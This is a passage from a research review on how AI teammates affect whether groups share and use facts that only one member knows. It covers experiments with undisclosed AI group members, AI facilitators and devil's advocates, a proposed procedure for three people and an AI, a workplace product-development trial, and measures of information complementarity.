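Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, went further and did not tell people that an AI might be present. They placed 905 adults in online groups of three, where up to two members were AI systems with names such as Kevin or Bob. Supportive AI teammates encouraged people and looked for agreement, while contrarian ones challenged whatever the group seemed to be settling on.

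Participants could hardly tell who was human. They correctly identified an AI 31% of the time and mistook a person for an AI 28% of the time.

In groups of two people and one AI, the contrarian version of the AI lowered psychological safety (the feeling that one can speak up or admit a mistake without being punished) by 0.67 standard deviations. Raters who didn't know which groups had an AI also rated those discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower in quality. The supportive version raised quality by 0.59 standard deviations but did not reliably change psychological safety. The raters apparently judged the whole chat, so the AI's own messages could have directly raised or lowered the quality ratings.

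People who feel less safe might not mention an unshared fact, especially one that contradicts the majority. But the groups with a contrarian AI also had the best result in the experiment. In one of the three tasks, people ranked items by how useful they would be after a winter plane crash, first alone and then again after the discussion. Those who had talked with another person and a contrarian AI improved their rankings more than people in all-human groups, so an unpleasant discussion can evidently still be informative.

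*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same research group, examined how much people wrote in 92 groups doing the winter survival task, 64 of which included a GPT-5 teammate. Neither version of the AI significantly changed how much people contributed or how evenly they took part. The quality of a person's reasoning predicted how much their ranking improved, but the amount they wrote did not.

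The two papers are probably not independent. They describe the same pilot test and report almost the same number of people doing the survival task (215 and 212) in the kinds of group that both cover. Together, they suggest that a contrarian AI can make people feel less safe without making them write less. Neither paper shows whether people held back particular facts, and the task did not give different facts to different members.

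The AI in these groups also had limits that kept it from dominating. It checked the chat about every 25 seconds, wrote a message half the time, and could not post more than three in a row. At that rate it would post about 12 messages in ten minutes. The average group exchanged 34, so the AI wrote roughly a third of the messages, the same share as an equal member.

### Do people still mention their own facts?

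The experiment with the chatbot Alex allows a rough check for displacement in a real hidden profile. Teams with the partly informed version of Alex mentioned 58% of the 24 unshared facts, or about 14. Alex held eight of the 24, and the two students held the other 16. Even if every team mentioned all eight of Alex's facts, the students must have brought out at least about six of their 16, or 37%. Teams of three students without an AI mentioned 39% of their unshared facts.

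By this estimate, Alex displaced few if any of the students' own facts. If some of Alex's facts stayed unmentioned, the students must have contributed more than 37%. But Alex wrote only when someone typed a question, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that joins in unprompted.

AI facilitators don't seem to reduce what people share either. Groups choosing a host city mentioned more facts with an AI facilitator, in about as many messages. The common AI that Córdova and colleagues tested also brought out more unshared facts about the best candidate.

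An AI may even help some people speak. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested an AI that supported junior members who disagreed with their seniors. In interviews, participants said that it encouraged juniors to contribute by making them feel that at least somebody was on their side. This could help a junior member bring up an unshared fact, though participants' impressions are weaker evidence than a count of what they said.

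Results from other tasks are mixed. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams that included an AI talked less often and more briefly than all-human teams, and the gap was clearest when the task was difficult. People in such a task talk mainly to coordinate their actions, so they may not have needed to say as much. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a study of software teams, found no significant link between AI use and how often people coordinated with each other. Teams that used more AI had less fragmented communication, but the study can't show that AI was the reason.

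Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, and people may adapt over time. *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 student teams that met weekly with an AI teammate for five weeks. The students did not find the AI very helpful, but their opinion of how well the team worked together improved. Every team had an AI, so the improvement may have come only from the students getting to know each other.

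### Role, length and frequency

The experiments differ in how the AI took part, which gives some indication of when displacement is likely.

| Experiment | AI's role | When it wrote | Message length | What happened to people's talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain rescue | Peer | More than any student | At most 50 tokens, or about 40 words | Less response to each other |
| Winter survival | Undisclosed peer | About every 50 seconds on average | Varied | No reliable change in amount or balance |
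| Airline pilot | Informed advisor | When someone asked | Could list 24 facts or more | Little or no loss of students' own facts |
| Host city | Facilitator | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | 79 words on average | As many messages, more facts |
| New professor | Facilitator | When it scored an intervention as useful | At most 75 words | More unshared facts with a common AI |

Long AI messages don't appear to be the main reason people share less. The AI in the rescue experiment had the tightest limit on message length, while the facilitators wrote long messages and people still shared as much or more.

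The AI's share of the conversation is a more plausible explanation. The clearest harm occurred where the AI talked most, and an AI peer that took only about an equal share did not reduce how much people wrote. The AI's role may also matter, because a facilitator's questions give people a reason to speak, while a peer's opinions give them something else to discuss. Both explanations are conjectures. The experiments also used different tasks, models and measures, and none of them varied the AI's share alone.

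A direct test would put three people in every group, give them a hidden profile, and change only how often the AI may write. Researchers would need to count the unshared facts that the people themselves bring up. Counting messages could be misleading, because a group loses no information if the AI merely keeps someone from repeating a merit of option B for the fourth time.

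## Procedures for getting neglected facts said and used

Whether an AI helps a group depends partly on how the group runs its discussion, such as when people reveal their preferences and whether anyone writes the facts down. A group can settle these matters before it meets. An *elicitation protocol* is a fixed procedure for getting members, human or AI, to state what only they know. Psychologists tried such protocols on human groups long before language models existed. Several of these procedures brought out more facts without improving the decision, so a group also needs a way to make sure it uses what it hears.

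### When people don't mention what only they know

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, reviewed earlier attempts to make groups favour shared facts less. Warning members that their information differed had no effect, and neither did telling them to collect all the facts before stating a preference. Knowing where to look for unshared facts did help, but in practice hardly anyone knows beforehand which facts are unshared.

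People are more likely to know who specialises in what, and in the 1990s Stewart and Stasser, among others, studied the effect of announcing this. In one experiment from that decade, groups solving a murder mystery mentioned more unshared clues and performed better when members knew which of them had extra information. Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2013), in *Assigned experts with competitive goals withhold information in group decision making*, suspected that this benefit depends on cooperation. They gave 48 groups of three students the road-accident case that Toma and Butera had used. The experimenter announced to some groups which suspect each member knew more about, and told others only that their members' information differed slightly.

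| | Experts announced | No experts announced |
|---|---|---|
| Unshared clues mentioned, cooperating groups | 93% | 83% |
| Unshared clues mentioned, competing groups | 45% | 63% |
| Discussion time, cooperating groups | 95 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Discussion time, competing groups | 193 seconds | 114 seconds |

The drop from 63% to 45% was only borderline significant, but it fits with the finding that competing members thought each other less competent when everyone had an expert role. The announcement had no reliable effect on the decision. About 91% of the cooperating groups found the culprit, which left them little room to improve, compared with 4% of the competing groups.

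An AI could be introduced in a similar way. If Ruth hears that the AI has read the candidates' references but not the interview notes, she knows what to ask it and what to tell it. The students who chose a pilot with Alex were given no such description.

An AI could also work out who knows what by following the conversation, as Westby and Riedl's program does. To decide what a teammate needs to hear, the program measures the gap between two people's estimated beliefs with a formula called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

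D = Σ Q × ln(Q/P)

Q is the probability one person gives to each answer, P is the probability the teammate gives to it, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose Ruth gives A an 80% chance of being the better option and Omar gives it 30%. The gap is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.53. If a message would raise Omar's estimate to 60%, the gap would fall to 0.09. The program sends the message that would leave the smallest gap, or nothing if no message would reduce the gap.

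Westby and Riedl simulated this using recorded chats from 29 teams of five. The people had named the right thief 66.2% of the time. The program was right 77.2% of the time when it only followed the same messages, and 82.1% when each copy could also send one message to each teammate. With randomly chosen messages it reached 79.0%, so choosing them well added about three points. All the program's scores are for its own answers, and nobody knows whether people would have used the messages equally well.

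The simulation also fell short of the idea, because each copy could send only messages that its person had already sent or received. It could pass clues along but never bring out an unmentioned one. Passing clues along is useful when some members can't write to each other directly, as in many of these teams, but much less so in a meeting where everyone hears everything. A facilitator might get more out of the same estimates by using them to decide whom to question.

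### When early agreement ends the search

Withholding preferences can help, even though instructing groups to collect facts first did not make them discuss more unshared facts. In three of the four experiments in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010), some participants received invented information about the other members' preferences. They were less likely to solve the hidden profile than participants who received none, apparently because they paid less attention to the facts that followed.

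The fourth experiment used 60 groups of three students who met face to face to choose among three job candidates. Groups that began by exchanging preferences were far less successful, again because they attended less to the information (Jarrett, 2010, *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*). Hiding preferences therefore improves how well people listen to the facts they get, whereas the older instruction was meant to change which facts people mention, and failed. Instructions are also easy to ignore, which may matter here. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions start with an exchange of preferences. Meeting software could enforce the rule by hiding everyone's vote until the group has shared its facts, though this is an inference from the experiments.

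Disagreement can still help a group whose members hold back their preferences at the start. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real dissent benefits groups, and Greitemeyer and colleagues attribute this to more intense and less lopsided discussion. An organiser who can choose the members could ask candidates for their preferences in private and pick people who disagree. Most committees already have their members, however, so researchers have tried to create disagreement artificially.

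Greitemeyer and colleagues tested a procedure in which each of three members argues for one of three options, whatever they really think. The members then swap until everyone has argued for every option. Without the swaps, someone assigned to defend B would never mention a fault of B that only they knew. Groups using this procedure discussed more shared and unshared facts than groups that talked freely. Over four tasks, they mentioned more and more unshared facts, but their decisions did not significantly improve.

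Greitemeyer and colleagues also point out a weakness in the older evidence for such techniques. In the usual experiments on devil's advocates, every member had the same information, so the benefit may have come from individuals thinking harder about what they had already read, which wouldn't bring out unshared information.

The same limitation applies to the best-known test of an AI in this role. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone in a group read the same profile, then saw a prediction from a statistical model that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. In some groups, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 argued against either the majority's view or the model's prediction. It either posted three short criticisms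 at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

Of the four chatbot versions, only the one that kept arguing against the model's prediction significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = .047). If no version had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about one in six. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. This is discouraging for hidden profiles, where the majority's preference is the obstacle, but the chatbot had no new facts to offer, and without them an objection gives a group little reason to change its view.

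Using an AI does avoid one problem with human advocates. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that people who argue against their group on instruction lack authenticity and risk losing the group's acceptance. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes that the AI speak for people who really disagree, by presenting a minority member's opinion as its own. Joan could then tell the AI about a merit of A that she didn't want to raise in front of her manager. But Ruth and Omar couldn't ask Joan how she knew, and she would get no credit if she was right. *Voice for the Voiceless*, which studied an AI devil's advocate in groups of unequal status, reports a similar trade-off between anonymity and recognition.

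An AI that supports a minority's conclusion without giving the minority's reasons gives people even less to work with. Pescetelli, Reichert and Rutherford (2022), in *A variational-autoencoder approach to solve the hidden profile task*, had 30 online teams of ten people forecast rain. Three weather indicators mattered equally, but in each team five people saw only the first, three saw only the second, and two saw only the third. After 110 practice rounds, members could see each other's forecasts and revise their own. Half the teams then had a bot that had learned from the practice rounds which members' forecasts tended to move together, and the other half had a bot that guessed at random.

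The trained bot gave a cluster of N people a weight of (1/N)^2. For clusters of five, three and two people, the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.25, so the two-person cluster accounted for about 62% of the bot's opinion. Opinions in the team ended up further apart with this bot, but team accuracy did not significantly improve.

One reason may be that the bot had too little influence. If it took the place of a randomly chosen member, the three indicators' shares of the team's opinion would move, on average, from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 46%, 30% and 24%, still far from the ideal of a third each. A stronger bot would also not have changed the fact that members exchanged only forecasts, so nobody could explain that the wind pointed to rain.

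### When the facts come out but don't change the decision

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt showed that people who have read every fact may still keep a mistaken first choice. One remedy is to have them review the evidence option by option. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people who listed all the information and arranged it by option were more likely to identify both the best and the worst option. They worked individually, so the experiment shows that a list can help people weigh what they have heard, but not that a group would produce a complete list.

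Asking a group to rank all the options works on a similar principle. A group that only has to pick a winner can stop once everyone likes one option, but ranking makes the group at least compare the options it would otherwise have dropped. This adds nothing when there are only two options, since ranking them is the same as choosing. It should help most when the best option looks mediocre on each member's information sheet and nobody would otherwise bring it up.

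An AI can do the listing, and it can also ask for the facts. Hsu's experiment separated these functions by having the AI do one of four things:

| | AI doesn't ask questions | AI asks questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't combine information | Silent AI: most accurate decisions, strongest sense of autonomy | More unshared facts, but worse decisions and lower satisfaction |
| AI combines information | People found it helpful, but too few new facts came out to improve decisions | Costs of the questions partly offset |

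Hsu found a positive interaction between asking and combining, meaning that the two functions together did better than their separate effects would predict. An AI that does both can still leave groups worse off than a silent AI. For example, suppose that groups with a silent AI succeed 50% of the time, that asking alone lowers this by 15 percentage points, and that combining alone lowers it by 5. Adding these effects predicts a 30% success rate for groups whose AI does both. If those groups actually succeed 40% of the time, the interaction is positive, but their success rate is still 10 points lower than with a silent AI.

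The experiment is therefore evidence against asking for facts without helping people organise them, but it does not yet support using an AI that does both. Overload is still the most likely reason the questions did harm, though Hsu lists the measurement of mental load among the study's limitations. The AI also had to fit its questions and summaries into a live chat. Written lists might have been easier to handle because people can go back to them.

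### When the AI has facts that nobody else has

The protocols for people are based on the assumption that a member will say what they know if somebody removes the obstacles. The obstacles are different for an AI, which may copy the group's opinion, give only the facts that support its recommendation, or wait until someone asks.

People can keep the AI from copying the group by getting its answer before it reads theirs. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 American doctors, who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4 in the winter of 2024–25. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first. Others wrote down their own answers, pasted them into the AI with the case, and then decided whether to revise them. In both versions, the AI could set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

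| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| AI gives the second opinion | 82% |
| AI gives the first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, although doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The scores without AI come from the first answers of the doctors who later got a second opinion, so part of their seven-point gain may come from looking at the case again.

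The order had a clearer effect on the AI. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each version and checked whether all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list, which was meant to be independent. They did in 48% of cases where the AI had seen the doctor's answers and 3% where it had answered first. The 3% is surprisingly low, because doctors who had just read the AI's list could have copied from it. The AI was instructed to disregard the doctor's answers, but this didn't always work.

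Having the AI answer first creates the opposite risk, since people may copy it. The simplest way to avoid both problems is for the person and the AI to write their answers before seeing each other's, with the AI working in a separate conversation that contains only the case. The trial didn't test this arrangement. It also didn't use a hidden profile, because the doctor and the AI read the same description, so neither had an unshared fact.

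The AI's independent answer should list facts and leave any recommendation for later. With this order, bad advice like Alex's should be less likely to discredit the facts, and the AI should be less likely to omit facts that count against its choice. No experiment with people appears to have tested this order.

An AI that has read thousands of pages can't list everything, so someone needs to ask it directly for relevant facts that nobody has mentioned. "What do you think of B?" invites a summary of B. A better request is "Which facts in your files would matter to this choice and are missing from our list, including any that count against the option we prefer?" The AI needs the group's list to answer this, so the request should come after the AI has given its independent answer. This wording is untested in mixed groups.

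The last protocol is to have the AI give a source for each fact so that someone can check it. In the clinical trial, the AI told one doctor that a patient had a fever. The doctor objected that the case didn't include one, and the AI conceded that a temperature of 99.6 °F was not technically a fever. The doctor could catch the mistake because the case was available to read. When only the AI has read a document, a link to the passage lets people catch such mistakes. It also lets a second member confirm a true fact that the group might otherwise doubt. People testing the meeting assistant Jarvis wanted such sources on screen, but the study didn't measure whether they improved decisions.

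### A procedure for three people and an AI

These findings suggest a sequence of steps a small group could follow. Suppose A and B are job candidates, and an AI joins Ruth, Omar and Joan. The AI has read about all four of B's merits and two further merits of A that nobody else has read about. A now has eight merits and B still has four, but each of the four members starts out knowing only two of A's merits and all four of B's.

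1. **The organiser says who has seen what.** Ruth interviewed the candidates, Omar read their work samples, Joan spoke to former colleagues and the AI read the references. Experiments support this for people who are cooperating. Including the AI is an inference.
2. **Each person writes a private list.** It contains every fact they know for or against each candidate, and no preference. The evidence supports keeping preferences back, and paid students did much better with their fact sheets in front of them. Private lists are an untested way of combining the two.
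3. **The AI writes its own list.** It gets the question and its files but not the other lists. It gives a source for each fact and makes no recommendation. The clinical trial supports keeping its first answer separate, and the rest is inferred.
4. **The AI merges the lists into one table.** Each candidate has a column, and each fact appears once. Arranging facts by option has helped individuals. The three people then check that nothing of theirs is missing, a precaution that seems sensible because the AI in the clinical trial failed to display its joint analysis in 10% of second-opinion cases.
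5. **Everyone looks for gaps.** The AI asks each person one question about their own area, for instance whether Joan heard anything about how A handles deadlines. Then Ruth asks the AI which relevant facts in its files are still missing. Hsu's results show that questions can bring out more facts, but also that they can do harm when nobody organises the answers. Asking the AI in return is an inference from tests on groups of models.
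6. **Somebody checks the facts that only one member knows.** Omar opens the references and finds the two merits that only the AI had listed. Ruth and Joan explain how they learned theirs. This follows from the research on social validation, but its effect on decisions with an AI is untested.
7. **The three people judge the candidates privately and then compare.** If they disagree, they go back to the facts behind the disagreement, which makes use of real dissent. If they all choose B, the AI points to the entries in the table that count most against B. Pointing to facts seems more promising than staging an argument, given the weak results for artificial dissent, but this version is also untested.
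8. **The people decide.** They can ask for the AI's recommendation after they have recorded their own views. This order is an inference too.

No experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence. The sampling model does show why it tries to do two things at once, to get people's facts out and to make the AI's facts believable. Assume that the AI states both of its merits of A. If the others believe them, each person knows four merits of A and needs one more from a colleague. All three get one if at least two of them mention something. When each merit comes up with probability 0.4, the chance that a given person mentions at least one of their two is 1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64, and the chance that at least two people do is

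3 × 0.64^2 × 0.36 + 0.64^3 = 0.70

The table compares this with what happens if people dismiss the AI's facts, or if written lists raise the probability to 0.8.

| Chance that all three people count more merits for A | They dismiss the AI's facts | They believe the AI's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Each person mentions a fact with probability 0.4 | 4% | 70% |
| Each person mentions a fact with probability 0.8 | 66% | Over 99% |

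The larger difference here comes from believing the AI, partly because the AI states its facts with certainty while the people may not. The model also assumes that everyone counts merits and weights them equally, the step real groups find hardest.

### What the procedure costs

The sequence takes time and attention. Ruth, Omar and Joan have only a dozen merits to read, but the airline-pilot task had forty facts, and a real file could have hundreds. Merging duplicates shortens the table, and the group can limit each gap-filling round to one question per person. If the lists in step 4 are nearly identical, the group probably isn't facing a hidden profile and can skip most of the remaining steps. This shortcut is risky when people have listed only what seemed obvious to them.

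Asking an AI for more facts also risks getting false ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, could consult GPT-4o about invented cases. Those whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though only about 70% of the participants consulted it. Everett and colleagues, who planted no errors, found that doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after an AI second opinion and rose in 36%.

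A fuller table gives some protection against false entries. If a group knows of five merits of A and four of B, one false merit of B produces a tie. If it knows of all eight merits of A, four false ones would have to pass the check to produce a tie. Real facts differ in weight, though, and one invented account of misconduct could outweigh all eight merits.

Irrelevant additions do a different kind of damage, because a group that learns to ignore the AI will also ignore it when it has the deciding fact. The AI devil's advocate that Chiang and colleagues tested sometimes repeated itself or kept asking about details that the defendants' profiles didn't include, and some participants ignored it or made fun of it.

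People may also feel that the decision is no longer theirs. Hsu's groups reported the greatest autonomy when the AI stayed silent. In the experiment on reoffending, groups whose chatbot kept challenging the model's prediction were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.8 out of 5) than people without a chatbot did (4.4). An organisation that judges such procedures by how satisfied people are could therefore drop one that works. Having people write first and decide last may preserve some of their sense of control, but nobody has measured that step's effect either.

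## Teams at work, where nobody has listed the facts

Teams at work have no experimenter to list the relevant facts or set a right answer. Their members can't list everything they know, and they may disagree about what counts as a good decision.

Most of the evidence on unshared facts comes from groups that researchers put together for an experiment. Studies of standing teams have mostly measured general openness, often by asking members how freely they communicate. In the meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, only two studies, with a total of 140 teams, related the sharing of facts that not every member knew to an objective result such as profit. The correlation was .24, about half the correlation across all measures of performance.

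People at work may also keep quiet for reasons that are absent from laboratory experiments. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for software that passes on employees' know-how, attributes most unshared workplace knowledge to how organisations are set up, not to concealment. It says that employees don't know who could use what they know, and that nothing prompts them to share it.

One laboratory finding does seem to carry over. *Does information sharing always improve team decision making?* (2016), a study of new product development, found that sharing information did not lead to the best decisions when members held different information. *Information Sharing Always Helps Team Decisions?* reports that using the information did help in that case, and that the problem was worse in teams that combined different business functions.

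### Product development at Procter & Gamble

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested AI on this kind of work at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. The journal version covers 791 employees. Each spent one day between May and July 2024 developing a proposal, such as a new product or package, to meet a real need of their own business unit.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Every pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side, and they worked online. The AI was a chat tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old. Evaluators who didn't know how each proposal was produced scored its quality from 1 to 10.

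| | Proposals | Quality, compared with working alone without AI | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without AI. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .24).

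AI also led people to propose ideas outside their specialism. Evaluators rated how technical each proposal was. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared.

An R&D specialist working alone had no commercial colleague to ask, so the commercial ideas must have come from the model or from knowledge the model prompted the specialist to recall. Many participants also took more than 75% of their final text from the AI's output. AI apparently supplied knowledge that people who rarely worked on new products lacked, too. Among them, those working alone with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those working alone without it, while unaided pairs scored only 0.02 higher.

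None of this shows that colleagues pooled their unshared facts, because the people working alone had no colleagues to learn facts from. A language model can explain in general how shoppers choose a razor, but it has no access to the fact that a particular retailer turned down similar packaging last spring if only one sales manager heard about it. A proposal can balance technical and commercial ideas and still miss that fact. The balance could make the omission harder to notice, since the proposal reads as though both departments had contributed.

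The results for pairs are harder to interpret. Unaided pairs tended to write proposals that were either technical or commercial, which the researchers think reflects the view of the more influential member. Pairs with AI showed less of this split, but the evidence is thin. The researchers' measure of two-way clustering was 0.564 without AI, only just above the usual threshold for two clusters of about 0.555, and 0.482 with it. Even if the difference is real, the AI could have helped the quieter person contribute or given both people the same general ideas.

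The researchers recorded every exchange with the AI and transcribed the pairs' conversations, so it should be possible to trace where many of the points in a proposal first came up. But nobody recorded what each person knew beforehand, so there is no way to identify facts that someone knew but never mentioned.

AI also seems to have helped more with producing ideas than with choosing among them. Everyone wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Unaided pairs picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average because the whole set was better. In a hidden-profile task, the group is given its options and is tested only on which one it chooses.

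### When people have reasons to misreport

The Procter & Gamble pairs were mostly strangers who worked together for a day towards the same goal. Colleagues in a standing team often have different goals, and in laboratory experiments, competing group members held back facts that only they knew. In *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, Sinchaisri and Wang (2026) used a mathematical model to work out how a shared assistant should handle such conflicts.

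The model has two workers. Each knows whether their own area needs an increase or a decrease in activity, and whether they personally want a stronger or weaker response than the firm does. The assistant knows a project-wide forecast that determines how large the response should be, and it shares the firm's goals. Events happen in this order:

1. The firm commits to a rule for how much of the forecast the assistant will reveal.
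2. The assistant gives both workers the same information about the forecast.
3. Each worker sends the assistant a report that nobody can check.
4. The assistant forwards both reports unchanged.
5. Each worker decides what to do in their own area.

Suppose Ruth and Omar manage two sales regions, and Ruth's region needs to expand. If the forecast is 1.3, the firm wants her to expand by 1.3. An ambitious manager would want 2.3 and a cautious one 0.3. Both managers also want their actions to be similar, with a weight of 0.2 on this and 0.8 on reaching their own target.

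Ruth is cautious, but she can claim to be ambitious. Omar will adjust towards what he thinks she wants, by one sixth of that amount on average. Ruth wants his adjustment to be as close as possible to her own target.

| Forecast | Ruth's target | Omar's average adjustment if she is honest | Omar's average adjustment if he believes she is ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
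| 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Ruth brings Omar closer to what she wants by being honest if the forecast is 1.1, and by exaggerating if it is 1.3. At 1.2, the two work equally well. So if both managers know the forecast is above 1.2, Omar has no reason to believe what Ruth says about her ambitions.

The assistant can prevent this by being less precise. If it reveals only that the forecast is between 1.1 and 1.3, Ruth has to plan for the average, 1.2, and gains nothing by exaggerating. The firm gives up some accuracy but learns more from the managers. When every forecast from 1.01 to 1.35 is equally likely, the best rule is to hide the exact figure if it falls between about 1.10 and 1.30 and reveal it otherwise.

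In general, workers report their preferences honestly when the expected forecast is no higher than

(1 + γ)β/h,

where γ is the weight on matching each other's actions, β is how far the workers' wishes differ from the firm's, and h is how strongly the right response depends on the forecast. In the example, this is 1.2 × 1/1 = 1.2. Hiding part of the forecast to keep preference reports honest helps the firm only when γ is below about 0.41. With a stronger need to coordinate, workers who know each other's private wishes accommodate them too much, and the firm does better if they report only the facts about their areas.

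In this example, Ruth is tempted to misreport how far she wants to go, but not whether her region needs to expand. The managers report the facts about their regions honestly as long as both want to move in the direction the firm wants. That changes when the forecast is below 1, because a cautious manager then wants to move in the opposite direction.

The assistant may then do better to ask for reports before revealing the forecast. Suppose the forecast could be anything from 0 to 2, and the assistant will reveal only whether it is in the upper or lower half. A cautious manager who knows that it is in the lower half has a reason to misreport her region's needs. If she has to report first, she would lose three times as much from lying when the forecast turns out high as she would gain when it turns out low, so she reports honestly. The assistant can still give her the forecast before she acts.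 Collecting reports before revealing anything that might influence them could therefore help even when people would misreport out of self-interest, not just bias.

Working together repeatedly can make people more honest or less. If Ruth claims to be ambitious, her claim also affects how Omar responds to her the next time. In the example, the average forecast is 1.18, slightly below the threshold, so a false reputation for ambition would on balance hurt her later. If she cares about a second round as much as the first, she is honest at forecasts up to 1.22 instead of 1.20. If forecasts were usually above the threshold, a second round would make exaggeration more tempting.

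The benefits of withholding are often small. In one of Sinchaisri and Wang's numerical examples, where everyone agreed on the direction, revealing the full forecast reduced the firm's losses by 3.3% compared with letting the workers talk without it. Choosing what to hide reduced them by only another 0.07%. In an example where workers could favour opposite directions and had a strong need to coordinate, hiding part of the forecast cut the firm's losses by 4.9%. But it raised the workers' losses by 3.7%, so employees might reasonably refuse to use such an assistant.

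This is a theory that assumes workers calculate perfectly, forget nothing, and know exactly which of their facts matter. It therefore applies to deliberate misreporting, not to the more ordinary reasons facts go unmentioned. A human go-between with the same forecast could also follow the same rules.

### Measuring what the team's decisions leave out

Without a list of facts, nobody can count how many the team shared. But if a team makes many similar decisions and later learns the results, researchers can check whether some piece of information would have improved those decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a measure for this, based on the idea that any information people use must show up in their decisions.

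Let D be the decisions people made and V some additional information, such as an AI's prediction. R(D) is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only D, knows how often each decision has been right in the past, and makes the best choice on that basis. R(D ∪ V) is the payoff if the ideal decision-maker sees V as well. The complementary value of V is

R(D ∪ V) − R(D).

Suppose a team forecast whether each of 100 product launches would meet its sales target, and an AI warned about some of them. Each correct forecast is worth one point.

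| Team's forecast | AI warning | Launches | Met the target | Missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will meet it | Yes | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Will meet it | No | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Will miss it | Yes | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Will miss it | No | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The team correctly predicted 35 successes and 35 failures, for a total of 70. Someone who also saw the warnings should overrule the team in the first row, where 11 of 14 launches failed. That person would be right 11 + 32 + 15 + 20 = 78 times, so the warnings have a complementary value of 8 points per 100 launches.

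On its own, the AI forecasts slightly less accurately than the team. Someone who predicted failure after each of the AI's warnings and success otherwise would be right 26 + 42 = 68 times, while the team is right 70 times. An AI that repeated the team's forecasts would also be right 70 times but would add no information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise argues that an assistant's value depends on how useful its information and the person's are together, not on the AI's value alone.

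The same calculation in reverse shows that the team's forecasts add 78 − 68 = 10 points to the AI's warnings, so the people know something that isn't in those warnings. Researchers could also collect Joan's private forecasts before each meeting and treat them as V. If these would have improved the group's final decisions, the group failed to benefit from something Joan knew.

Comparing people's decisions before and after they see the warnings shows whether they use them. The complementary value stays at 8 points if the team ignores every warning and falls to zero if it makes full use of them.

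Guo and colleagues tested the measure by having 421 people estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one had more than twice the complementary value because it used two pieces of information that participants saw only in a disguised form. It still reduced people's errors only slightly more than the other model did, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0. When the display also highlighted where the model had information that people's estimates tended to lack, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

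They also analysed existing data from people judging whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the information available, and people's own judgments about 15%. With the AI's help, people's judgments reached only about 30%, so people left much of the AI's information unused.

An advisor could be trained to provide only what is missing. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a text, such as a radiologist's report, and pick out the findings that would improve on an existing recommendation. During training, the model received a full reward for adding nothing when there was nothing useful to add. In controlled studies, its output improved decisions by people and AI systems.

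*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, notes that the measure covers only recorded information, and that it measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain. It would miss a fact that Joan never wrote down and that never influenced her judgment. In small samples, even random warnings can look useful, because the analyst picks the best response after seeing the results. Researchers therefore need to check the estimate on cases they didn't use to produce it.

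The measure also requires an agreed payoff. If R&D judges a launch by reliability and sales judges it by revenue, the same warning can be valuable by one standard and worthless by the other. Researchers can calculate both values but can't settle which one the team should care about.

### What a convincing field test would record

A field test should bring together what the laboratory and the Procter & Gamble experiment each recorded only in part.

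| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Each person's private notes and preference before the meeting, and the files the AI can read | Which known facts were unshared, and which option people favoured |
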